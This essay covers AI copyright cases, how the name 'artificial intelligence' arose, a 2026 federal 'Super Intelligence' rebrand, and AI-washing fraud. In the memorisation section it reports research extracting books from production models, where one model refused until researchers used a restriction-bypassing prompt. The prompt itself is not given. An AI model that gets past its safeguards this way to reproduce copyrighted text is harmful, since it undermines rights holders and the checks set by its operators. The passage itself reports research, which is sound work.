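In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) accepts that software can improve by analysing examples, "effectively learning to recognize patterns". The judges still ruled against Ross, and regarded the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in which one company had copied another's editorial work to compete with it.

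*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the judges' reasoning. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a tool for the same purpose, so the judges found its use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from some ten million free opinions. It used the headnotes because that was easier, and the judges held that ease does not justify copying. The second fair use factor slightly favoured Ross because headnotes are mostly factual, but the market factor counted against it because Ross wanted to replace Westlaw.

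The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first gave more weight to the software's learning. In 2023 he wrote that the use would be transformative if the software had only studied the language of the headnotes to learn how to find suitable quotations, and he left that question to a jury. In February 2025 he reversed himself. He wrote that Ross had taken the headnotes to make it easier to build a competing tool, and concluded, "So Ross's use is not transformative" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). He could reach this conclusion without finding that the software had learned less than he had previously supposed.

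A law student who studied headnotes and then answered questions using public court opinions would not infringe anyone's copyright, so the appeals court's decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning excuses copying. The decision could still allow training a chatbot whose purpose differs more from that of the works it was trained on. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect the parties in other AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

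### The pending case against OpenAI

In one of those cases, in New York, Judge Sidney Stein will decide whether OpenAI and Microsoft made fair use of books and news articles. Both sides have asked him to rule without a trial. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November, and he had not ruled by mid-November. According to Sag's *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, his decision will be the first on this question in the Second Circuit, which includes New York's federal courts, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

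OpenAI and Microsoft say that their models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them. The news publishers try to use this claim against the companies. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that the companies' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to generalise. If that is right, the companies may have trouble justifying the copying, much as Ross did when it had ten million free opinions to work from.

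One can also defend training without comparing it to human learning. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that courts have long allowed technical copying that does not communicate an author's expression to a new audience. His examples include Google's scanning of library books to make them searchable. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, replies that the Warhol decision undermines these cases and that the cases differ from AI training in any event. Sag's argument seems to me a better one for the companies than the comparison to human learning, because it does not require a judge to decide what learning is.

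Chatbots can also fetch an article from the web and put it in the model's input when they answer a question. This involves no training, so the comparison with a student's education does not apply. According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation told the court that training OpenAI's models was probably fair use but reproducing fetched pages in answers probably was not.

### Does the model contain the book?

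American judges have mostly asked whether AI companies could lawfully make copies for training. In Europe, two courts have considered whether the finished model is itself a copy, and they reached different answers within a week of each other.

*Getty Images v. Stability AI*, heard in the High Court in London, concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any training had taken place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument. She found that the model's parameters reflected patterns learned in training but did not store Getty's photographs, so they were not a copy. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

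On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs largely word for word in reply to simple requests. OpenAI argued that the model's parameters held no particular texts, only what it had learned from its training data as a whole. The judges found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the parameters must contain them in a form that a computer can reproduce, which they counted as copying. German law lets companies copy works to analyse them, but the judges held that this permission does not cover memorising them. OpenAI could still appeal.

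The two decisions conflict less than the headlines suggested. The model in the London case did not store the photographs, on the evidence before the judge, while the model in the Munich case reproduced nine songs almost intact. A model can learn general patterns and also memorise particular texts, so neither "it learns" nor "it copies" describes every model and every work.

### How much of a book comes out

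Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models. They used models with published parameters, so they could calculate how likely a model was to continue a passage exactly as the book does. The model assigns a probability to each correct token, and the probability of the whole passage is their product:

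P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The K2 Team's largest model reached a typical probability of about 0.38 per token in the main stage of its pretraining. At that level, the chance of producing 50 tokens in a row from a passage is about one in a billion trillion. For an even chance, a model needs about 0.986 per token. Cooper and colleagues could therefore tell memorised passages from lucky guesses very clearly.

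Most models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing 50-token passages that covered about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, and it could produce nearly the whole book when given only the first few words. The corresponding share of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was 0.13 per cent. Kadrey was the first-named author in the case against Meta, where the evidence showed that Llama would reproduce no more than about 50 words of any of the plaintiffs' books. That evidence might have been quite different if the plaintiffs had included a more famous author.

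Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang extended the work to commercial products in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model the opening of a book and kept asking it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent of the same Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused until the researchers used a prompt designed to get around its restrictions, and then produced 95.8 per cent. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4 per cent. The results reflect how well the companies blocked such requests as well as what the models had stored, and the companies have since replaced all four models.

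OpenAI calls memorisation "a rare failure of the learning process". The measurements suggest that few books are memorised, but those few include some of the most valuable. Famous books are probably more exposed because they are copied and quoted all over the web, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. Even a small model has room for them, since the whole first Harry Potter novel takes up less than half a megabyte.

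The Copyright Office was right that most readers retain only an imperfect impression of a book, but many Muslims learn the entire Quran by heart. At roughly 77,000 words, it is about as long as the first Harry Potter novel. Memorising it usually takes years of deliberate practice, whereas Llama memorised the novel as a side effect of learning to predict text.

The more important difference for copyright is what people can do with the memory. American law defines a copy as a material object from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, if necessary with a machine. Nobody treats a reader's brain as such an object. A file of parameters fits the definition much better, at least for passages that someone can extract from it, and Meta let anyone download Llama's parameters. The file would fit the definition just as well if the model had learned the book exactly as a person does.

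### If training were just like human learning

Older cases suggest that proving whether gradient descent and human learning are the same process would not settle whether the copying is lawful.

| US case | Purpose of the copying | Who or what was to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) | Research by a company's scientists | People | Not fair use |
| *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996) | Course packs for students | People | Not fair use |
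| *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009) | Detecting plagiarism | Nobody | Fair use |
| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) | Searching books | Nobody | Fair use |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), training | Building a language model | A model | Fair use |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026) | Building a legal search engine | A model | Not fair use |

In the Texaco case, scientists photocopied journal articles to keep up with their field. They were learning, but they still needed a licence. Judge Stein has to follow the rulings of the appeals court that decided the case. Michigan Document Services, a shop that sold photocopied readings to university students, lost its case even though the students used the copies to learn. Being businesses counted against both defendants, and the AI companies are businesses too.

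Learning has some relevance, because the fair use statute lists teaching, scholarship and research among its examples of favoured purposes. But the statute does not excuse all copying for those purposes, and it also protects some copying that involves no learning, such as Google's scanning of books.

Having learned a song does not excuse a person who later copies it either. In 1976 a judge found that George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine". The judge accepted that Harrison had not copied it deliberately and thought the tune had come from his subconscious memory. If a chatbot reproduces a protected song, the fact that the model learned it from experience would be no better a defence.

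The comparison between training and human learning is strongest on market dilution, where Alsup and Chhabria disagreed. Copyright has never entitled a novelist to damages because a former reader wrote a better novel. The Justice Department reaches Alsup's conclusion without his comparison to schoolchildren, arguing that competition from works that copy nothing is not the kind of harm that counts. Sag agrees, and points out that Chhabria's remarks on dilution did not decide his case. Chhabria can reply that the fourth fair use factor refers to the effect on the market and makes no exception for harm that results from learning.

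His objection also does not depend on whether Llama really learns. A child who learns to write well becomes one more writer, who needs weeks or months for each book, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once and sell access to millions of people. On Chhabria's view, even a machine that learned exactly as the child does could damage the market for the original books enough to make the copying unlawful.

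## Where did the name "artificial intelligence" come from, and who has changed it since?

"Artificial intelligence" is four years older than "machine learning", which Arthur Samuel put in the title of a 1959 paper. People often say it was a marketing term from the start, as in *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, the podcast network TWiT's summary of an interview with the historian Thomas Haigh. Nobody had an AI product to sell in the 1950s, so any marketing must have had other targets, such as foundations with grants to give or scientists looking for a field to join.

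### The Dartmouth proposal

The earliest known use of the name is in a grant application. In February 1955 John McCarthy, a 27-year-old assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer seminar. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* draws on the foundation's file and the notes of her husband Ray, who took part. In June McCarthy and Claude Shannon, a founder of information theory, met Robert Morison, who directed the foundation's biological and medical research. Morison was very unsure that there would be money for anything so visionary. Marvin Minsky of Harvard and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM then joined McCarthy and Shannon, and the four submitted a written proposal at the beginning of September.

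*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) called for a two-month study by ten men. The study would start from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of these goals in one summer.

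Although the proposal was bold about what machines might do, the four defined the "artificial intelligence problem" carefully, as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Samuel, who visited the workshop, later defined learning in much the same way. Neither definition depends on whether the machine really thinks or learns. Haigh, in *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the proposal was ambivalent about whether existing computers were already thinking.

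The budget came to $13,500, mostly for six salaries of $1,200 and for travel and rent. McCarthy later remembered asking for $15,000, and Hertog, in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, gives $14,000. The foundation granted $7,500, but the money came through only in December, after most of the people McCarthy wanted had made other plans for the summer.

The Dartmouth workshop ran for about eight weeks from mid-June 1956, but only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. Three to eight people usually came to the daily sessions. McCarthy recalled "no real joint work". Most participants who already had a project kept working on it, and few of the others started one.

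### The other names on offer

The researchers who met at Dartmouth did not agree on what to call their subject. These were the main possibilities:

| Name | Who used it | What it brought to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | Norbert Wiener and many others, from 1948 | Control and communication in animals and machines, especially feedback |
| Automata studies | Shannon and McCarthy, for a book of papers | The mathematics of abstract machines |
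| Complex information processing | Allen Newell and Herbert Simon | Programs that handle symbols |
| Thinking machines | The press, science fiction and some researchers | The goal, in its most provocative form |
| Artificial intelligence | McCarthy and his co-applicants | The same goal, in more academic language |

Cybernetics, which studied control through feedback, was the most established of these. Feedback means using the result of an action to correct the next one, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating off in a warm room. Ray Solomonoff told a girlfriend in a 1950 letter that cybernetics had been his main interest for four or five years.

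McCarthy explained his choice at least three times, always decades later. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (McCarthy, 1987), he traced it to the book of papers he had edited with Shannon. Shannon thought any title suggesting machine intelligence would sound arrogant, so they settled on *Automata Studies*. McCarthy had hoped people would write about intelligent machines, but he found many of the submissions pedestrian. So for the summer workshop he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast", meaning to state the aim openly and make it hard to retreat from.

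McCarthy gave a different reason in a book review, which *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024) quotes. He wrote that one purpose of the name was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought the cyberneticists' concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he said, "I had to call it something". He had a vague feeling that he had heard the phrase before, but he never traced it.

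These explanations are compatible, but they rest on what McCarthy remembered, late in life, about his twenties. He warned in 1987 that he had not consulted any documents and that the subject needed a historian. He got some details wrong, such as the sum he had asked for. In 2007 he said Shannon was already at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when they planned the workshop, but Shannon was still at Bell Labs.

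### Money, neutrality or rivalry?

The idea that the name was chosen to raise money rests mostly on its appearance in a funding request. Morison had doubts before the proposal was written, and it did not overcome them, since the foundation granted only about half the money requested. A more familiar name might have been safer. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation's natural sciences director, Warren Weaver, had written a well-known book with Shannon, and the foundation already had links to Wiener's research. The name did not please every employer either. McCarthy recalled that IBM was "intolerant" of AI from 1959 until about 1983, which probably hurt Rochester's career there.

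McCarthy did think the workshop and its name helped him later. When he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner, the head of a large MIT laboratory, that they wanted to start an AI project, Wiesner was enthusiastic rather than puzzled. They asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch, and he offered them six graduate students as well. But McCarthy explained in the oral history that Wiesner had already promised to support six mathematics students and did not know what to do with them.

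Solomonoff writes that McCarthy chose the name partly for its neutrality. It is neutral about methods, whereas a name such as "automata studies" would have suited some of the proposal's topics much better than others. Those topics included networks of artificial nerve cells, computer languages and the role of randomness in creativity. But it is hard to call the name neutral, since Shannon would have found it too arrogant for a book cover.

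McCarthy's own words support the explanation that the name came from rivalry with cybernetics, and later writers have adopted that view. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) describes the name as "allegedly a political choice" to stand out from neighbouring fields. The two fields also differed in approach, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) explains that Wiener's vision was closely tied to statistics, pattern recognition and control theory, whereas McCarthy emphasised logic. In the Soviet Union, where McCarthy's term had less influence, researchers went on calling the whole field cybernetics.

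But the break with cybernetics was less clean in 1956 than McCarthy's remark suggests. Wiener is not on Ray Solomonoff's list of those who attended the Dartmouth conference, but the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby and Warren McCulloch, another leading figure in the field, both came. Their presence does not fit a simple story in which McCarthy renamed cybernetics to get rid of Wiener. Ashby talked about his new book *Introduction to Cybernetics* and described a machine that rewired itself until it was stable. The historian Ronald Kline, who studied unpublished archives on the conference, describes the relations between cybernetics, automata studies and AI in the 1950s as complex.

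McCarthy probably wanted a name that stated the goal and did not already belong to someone else. Stanford University's *John McCarthy (1927-2011)* calls it ironic that a man with "little use for puffery" made his best-known contribution by "choosing a brand name". Haigh also calls AI a brand, but he does not mean it as an insult, because he considers every academic discipline a brand in a sense. A brand shows who owns something and helps to sell it, and this one helped to sell research projects to funding agencies and degree programmes to students. Haigh is more critical in IWM's *Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement of a talk in Vienna, where he calls AI "overhyped".

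McCarthy did choose the name to win people over, as is popularly claimed. The claim is misleading if it suggests that he put a false label on something that already existed, because in 1955 "artificial intelligence" was the name of a problem, not a finished machine.

### A name for a hope

Newell and Simon were the only people at Dartmouth, apart from Samuel, with results from a working program, and for some years they kept their own name for the field, "complex information processing". They were open about the goal, though, and Simon said in early 1956 that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. By 1969 he had reluctantly accepted the name "artificial intelligence". eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) quotes him as writing that it might be "easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it".

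Simon mostly wanted to cleanse the word "artificial". In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, where he accepted the name, he complained that his dictionary listed "sham" and "spurious" among the word's synonyms. His group had also used "simulation of cognitive processes", but "simulate" had the same problem because it can mean "pretend".

The mathematician James Lighthill attacked the name on other grounds in 1973. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the head of Britain's Science Research Council had asked Lighthill for a survey to help the council decide which AI research to fund. Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, the use of computers to study the brain, and a "bridge" between the two, which was largely building robots. He saw a future for the first two but thought the bridge had achieved little. If he was right, the name did not refer to a single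 subject. McCarthy answered that Lighthill had left out the main subject, which was how to solve problems intelligently, whatever the application and whether or not brains do it the same way.

Three years later, the AI researcher Drew McDermott made the most lasting criticism in his paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), which was about the names researchers gave to parts of their programs. Programmers use readable names, or mnemonics, to remind themselves what each part is for, but the computer ignores their meaning. A routine called UNDERSTAND runs exactly as it would under any other name. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" because they express what the programmer hopes the routine will do. He warned that they mislead many people, above all the programmer. He proposed calling the routine something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be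 persuaded that it understood anything.

One of McDermott's examples was Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a program that could solve certain puzzles by repeatedly reducing the difference between the current state and the goal. He thought the name had caused a lot of needless excitement and proposed "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, a 2026 paper on how people exploit ambiguous language about AI, still cites him.

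A field can take its name from a goal without claiming success. Nobody concludes from the phrase "fusion energy research" that fusion power stations are running. Haigh comes close to calling "artificial intelligence" the biggest wishful mnemonic of all when he describes AI as a discipline named after an objective it could not reach. But McDermott's criticism applies only once people use the name for what the field produces, and say that a company has built "an AI" or that a camera "has AI". Emily Bender and other present-day critics of the label object mainly to this use.

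### Dropping the label and picking it up again

Lighthill's report led to cuts in Britain, and popular histories say it brought on the first "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapsed. Haigh argues that there was no such winter in general, citing the growth of SIGART, the main American association for AI researchers, from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. These figures don't measure funding and are weak evidence about Britain, but membership would be unlikely to almost triple while most people were abandoning the field.

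A real winter followed the boom of the 1980s. In 1984 McDermott described a worst case to a conference panel on "The Dark Ages of AI", in which an American military programme to build self-driving vehicles and a Japanese government project to build a new generation of computers both fail, every start-up goes under, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Haigh judges that all of this had happened by 1989. The effect on the name lasted a long time. As late as 2005, John Markoff wrote in *The New York Times* that at the low point some computer scientists had avoided the term for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers.

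From the 1970s to the 1990s, the people who controlled the AI label mostly wanted to write rules for handling symbols. By the early 1980s, according to Haigh, the leading AI textbooks had dropped neural networks. Researchers who trained networks called their work pattern recognition, machine learning or, later, deep learning. Haigh observes that whether work on speech recognition or theorem proving counted as AI depended less on its technical content than on who did it, where they did it, and who funded it.

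In the 2010s the label "AI" came back into use, mainly for the methods it had once excluded. Neural networks began to win image recognition contests by large margins in 2012, and companies that had advertised "big data" or "machine learning" started to advertise AI. Google renamed its research division Google AI in 2018. That year Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, wrote that most of what the public was calling AI had been called machine learning for decades.

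Jordan also noted the irony that Wiener's programme had come to dominate the field under the name McCarthy coined. A cyberneticist of the 1950s would have recognised gradient descent at once as a form of feedback, but McCarthy would have found much less of his own logic-based approach in it.

The later history of the name supports the claim that "AI" is marketing better than the events of 1955 do. McCarthy chose an ambitious name when a modest one might have been easier to fund. Many researchers dropped the name in the late 1980s, when it sold badly, and many companies adopted it in the 2010s, when it sold well, though what they were doing changed little. Other computing labels, such as "electronic data processing" and "management information systems", went out of fashion and never returned. Haigh suspects that "AI" survived because it recalls science fiction stories about conscious machines,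 which "knowledge-based system" and "large language model" do not. Kline told the news agency AFP, in a report published by eNCA, that the name took off as the abbreviation "AI", along with companies such as OpenAI.

### "Super Intelligence"

Donald Trump, like Simon, dislikes the word "artificial". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the complaint to July 2025, when Trump said of AI, "it's not artificial, it's genius". In December he suggested "supreme intelligence". In September 2026 he told the United Nations that all American documents would use "super" from then on. He also asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super" and "superior". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that "super" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000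 votes.

On 29 September, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) after a summit with technology executives (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, and not to acknowledge the old term, "artificial intelligence". Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and statutes keep their wording because a president cannot rewrite them.

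The order's main stated reason is that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). This is historically doubtful. McCarthy and his colleagues envisioned machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence and improve themselves. Newell and Simon predicted in 1958 that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years, and in 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be able to replace people in every function in an organisation in less than 25 years. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are extraordinary, but they would have surprised the founders of AI mainly by taking so long.

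Stanciuc reports another reason from the White House's fact sheet, that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. The 1955 proposal did use the word "simulate", but McCarthy objected to the word "imitate" when an interviewer spoke of computers imitating intelligence. He related intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism did them.

The order changes the name without changing what it covers. It gives Super Intelligence the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set, and so influences a real or virtual environment. A spam filter fits this definition, and a programmable thermostat arguably does too. But researchers already use "superintelligence", normally written as one word, for a hypothetical system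 that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, which no one thinks a spam filter does. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the new term "more aspirational than accurate". Critics have made the same criticism of the old term since the 1970s.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. That deadline passed on 28 November, and he does not seem to have published a draft. Giella's article of 6 December still gives only the borrowed definition.

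Within a day, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from the same state, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not say "SI" either, except to describe a frontier language model close to real superintelligence.

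Federal officials have mostly complied. The State Department told diplomats to change all their documents. On 13 November, after a failure had grounded every flight in the country, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be involved. Mullin first corrected the reporter: "We call it 'SI' around here". Written documents are less consistent. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their names. Trump declared on 8 October that anyone who used the old term was "THE ENEMY", but his own White House was still using it at the time, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026).

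The order does not bind private companies, but some executives have followed it. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI, his company's AI unit, to SpaceXSI, and Mark Zuckerberg used the new term when presenting Meta's quarterly results. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told AFP that the term was "a poor choice of new brand", since people already frightened by "artificial" may find "super" more frightening. An industry lobbyist expected companies to say "super intelligence" when they talk to the administration, because the name "isn't a fight you need to pick".

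## What can the label "AI" hide?

Trump's order replaced the name "AI" in federal documents but kept a definition that covers everything from spam filters to language models. Critics had objected to that breadth long before the order. They say "AI" lets companies sell different kinds of products as one technology, or sell a technology they do not have. They also say it draws attention away from the people who do the work and from whether the product works. But calling it "just statistics" can mislead people too.

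### One name for many machines

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) lists some of the programs called "AI", including ones that predict the shapes of proteins, choose chess moves, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. Her list also includes software that supposedly identifies criminals by their faces. She argues that grouping all these programs under one name is part of the sales pitch, because a single thing that did so many jobs would seem able to learn as flexibly as a person. She writes that they are separate systems and "they are all purpose-built".

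The label "AI" can make bad products seem more credible by associating them with good ones. Protein prediction earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. That is no evidence that software can recognise a criminal's face, but someone who has heard that "AI" did the first may find the second easier to believe. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, lorries and spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means lorries.

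Wood (2026) points out that most critiques address "AI" in general, although the word covers many kinds of system, each with its own limitations. Wood therefore sorts the systems that armed forces call AI into types. An objection to software that picks targets may not apply to software that schedules repairs.

Bender's claim that every system is purpose-built was more accurate a few years ago. A single current model can translate a letter, describe a photograph and write a program in one conversation, and the leading models worked out the games of ARC-AGI-3 without instructions. So for part of Bender's list, "AI" now refers to one kind of machine. The rest of the list still consists of separate systems, and the makers of a face-matching program cannot cite a language model's abilities as evidence that their product works.

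The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, shows how hard it is to define everything called AI. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after its release but doesn't have to. Both a trained spam filter and an old-fashioned medical program that reasons from rules written by doctors fit this definition.

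In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that narrow the definition somewhat. They mention linear regression, the method behind y = wx, among the established techniques that can fall outside it. They also exclude chess programs that search through possible moves and score the positions without learning from data. On that reading, Deep Blue, the most famous AI of the 1990s, would mostly fall outside the definition.

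The broad definition does less harm in the Act than it would in an advertisement, because most of the Act's duties depend on what people use a system for. The Act sets many obligations for software that screens job applicants but hardly any for spam filters, and it has separate rules for general-purpose models.

### Is there any AI in it?

AI washing means claiming that a product or firm uses AI when it does not, or that it uses far more AI than it does. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how good a product is for the environment. Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, attributes AI washing partly to competition, which pushes firms to look technologically advanced.

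In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classified as AI companies and found no evidence that AI mattered to the product in about 40 per cent of them. These companies had not necessarily lied, since other people had often classified them that way. The figure is also out of date, because any start-up can now rent a language model over the internet. Nearly every company can truthfully say that it "uses AI", so customers now learn little from the claim.

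Albert Saniger, founder of the American shopping app Nate, told investors that customers could buy from any online shop with a single tap, and that AI would choose the size, enter the payment details and confirm the order. According to the Department of Justice's April 2025 announcement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in the Philippines allegedly entered the orders by hand. Prosecutors say that Saniger told staff to keep the rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard showing it, calling the figures a trade secret.

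CBS News reports further allegations from the indictment. When a deadly storm hit the Philippines in October 2021, Nate opened a second call centre in Romania to deal with the backlog, and Saniger had investors' orders moved to the front of the queue so they would not notice the delay. The company collapsed in 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything. They had put in over $42 million, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). The commission (SEC) regulates American investment markets and is suing Saniger separately.

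These are still allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025). The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) describes his case as the first over claims about AI to head for trial rather than settlement. The criminal and civil cases were both at an early stage when the firm wrote in June.

According to the prosecutors, Nate did have some AI. Saniger had bought the technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. The claim "Nate uses AI" may therefore have been true. The charges concern more specific statements, such as that the app worked "without human intervention". Saniger also allegedly told an investor that Nate was "an intelligent machine" and not a bot, then had his engineers build bots when the call centres could not keep up.

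Builder.ai is the best-known example of AI washing, but much of what people say about it is unproven. The London company, whose backers included Microsoft, promised to make ordering an app about as easy as ordering a pizza, with the help of an AI assistant named Natasha. It had raised more than $450 million by the time it became insolvent in May 2025, after a lender seized most of its cash. These facts are undisputed. Bloomberg reported that the company's 2024 sales were about a quarter of what it had told lenders to expect. It also reported that the company had exchanged inflated bills with an Indian firm, which the firm denied. Both reports concern accounting, and would be just as serious if Natasha had worked well.

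The story that spread furthest, which came from social media, was that Natasha had been 700 Indian engineers pretending to be a chatbot. Former employees told the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer* that this was false. They said that hundreds of developers did write the customers' apps, but that nobody had hidden this, and that a small team had built real tools on top of existing language models. The company had probably still exaggerated. In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that people were doing most of the work that the company credited to AI. People who had heard of cases like Nate's were evidently ready to believe the social media story.

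### What the regulators have punished

The SEC's first cases of this kind, in March 2024, were against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said it used machine learning to predict which companies were about to succeed, but the SEC found that it did not have the abilities it advertised. The two firms paid $400,000 between them without admitting or denying the findings. Quinn Emanuel also describes the case of Kubient, an advertising company that said its AI had caught far more fraud than its competitors' products, although it had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to a related criminal charge and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

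Cox Media Group and two smaller firms told local businesses that they could use AI to listen to conversations through people's phones and other devices and identify potential customers. "This service did not, in fact, listen in on consumers' conversations", said the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, in a statement quoted in MediaPost's *Cox Falsely Claimed To Target Ads Based On Conversations, FTC Charges*. The firms were instead reselling email lists at a large markup. They agreed to pay a total of $930,000, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August.

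In other cases, the alleged deception had little to do with AI itself. According to the FTC, Air AI misled small businesses about how much they could earn with its help. CFO Dive reports that the company settled in March 2026 for $18 million, of which its owners will pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest. In April, prosecutors charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which had marketed itself as an AI education company. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) notes that the alleged misconduct was conventional accounting and securities fraud. The SEC brought a similar case in autumn 2026 against a supposed crypto trading platform. According to Romero's *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (2026), the operators impersonated real financial advisers in WhatsApp groups and took $12.5 million from over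 300 people with trading signals that never existed.

Quinn Emanuel sees nothing legally new in these cases. Its lawyers compare the companies with Theranos, which misrepresented its blood tests, and with Nikola, whose prototype truck appeared to drive down a road in a video but was rolling downhill. The deception may be harder to notice with AI, however. A Nate customer saw only that the trainers arrived, and they would have arrived whether a model or a person in Manila had filled in the form.

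These cases also show that "AI" has some meaning, because nobody could lie by using a word that had none. That counts against Bender's remark that what companies mean by it is "venture capitalists, please give us money", which the Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes from an interview. The word's meaning is clear enough to exclude a call centre or an email list, but not to settle closer cases. In December 2025 the SEC's advisory committee asked for companies to define what they mean by it, though EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that this is still only a recommendation.

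### The people behind the product

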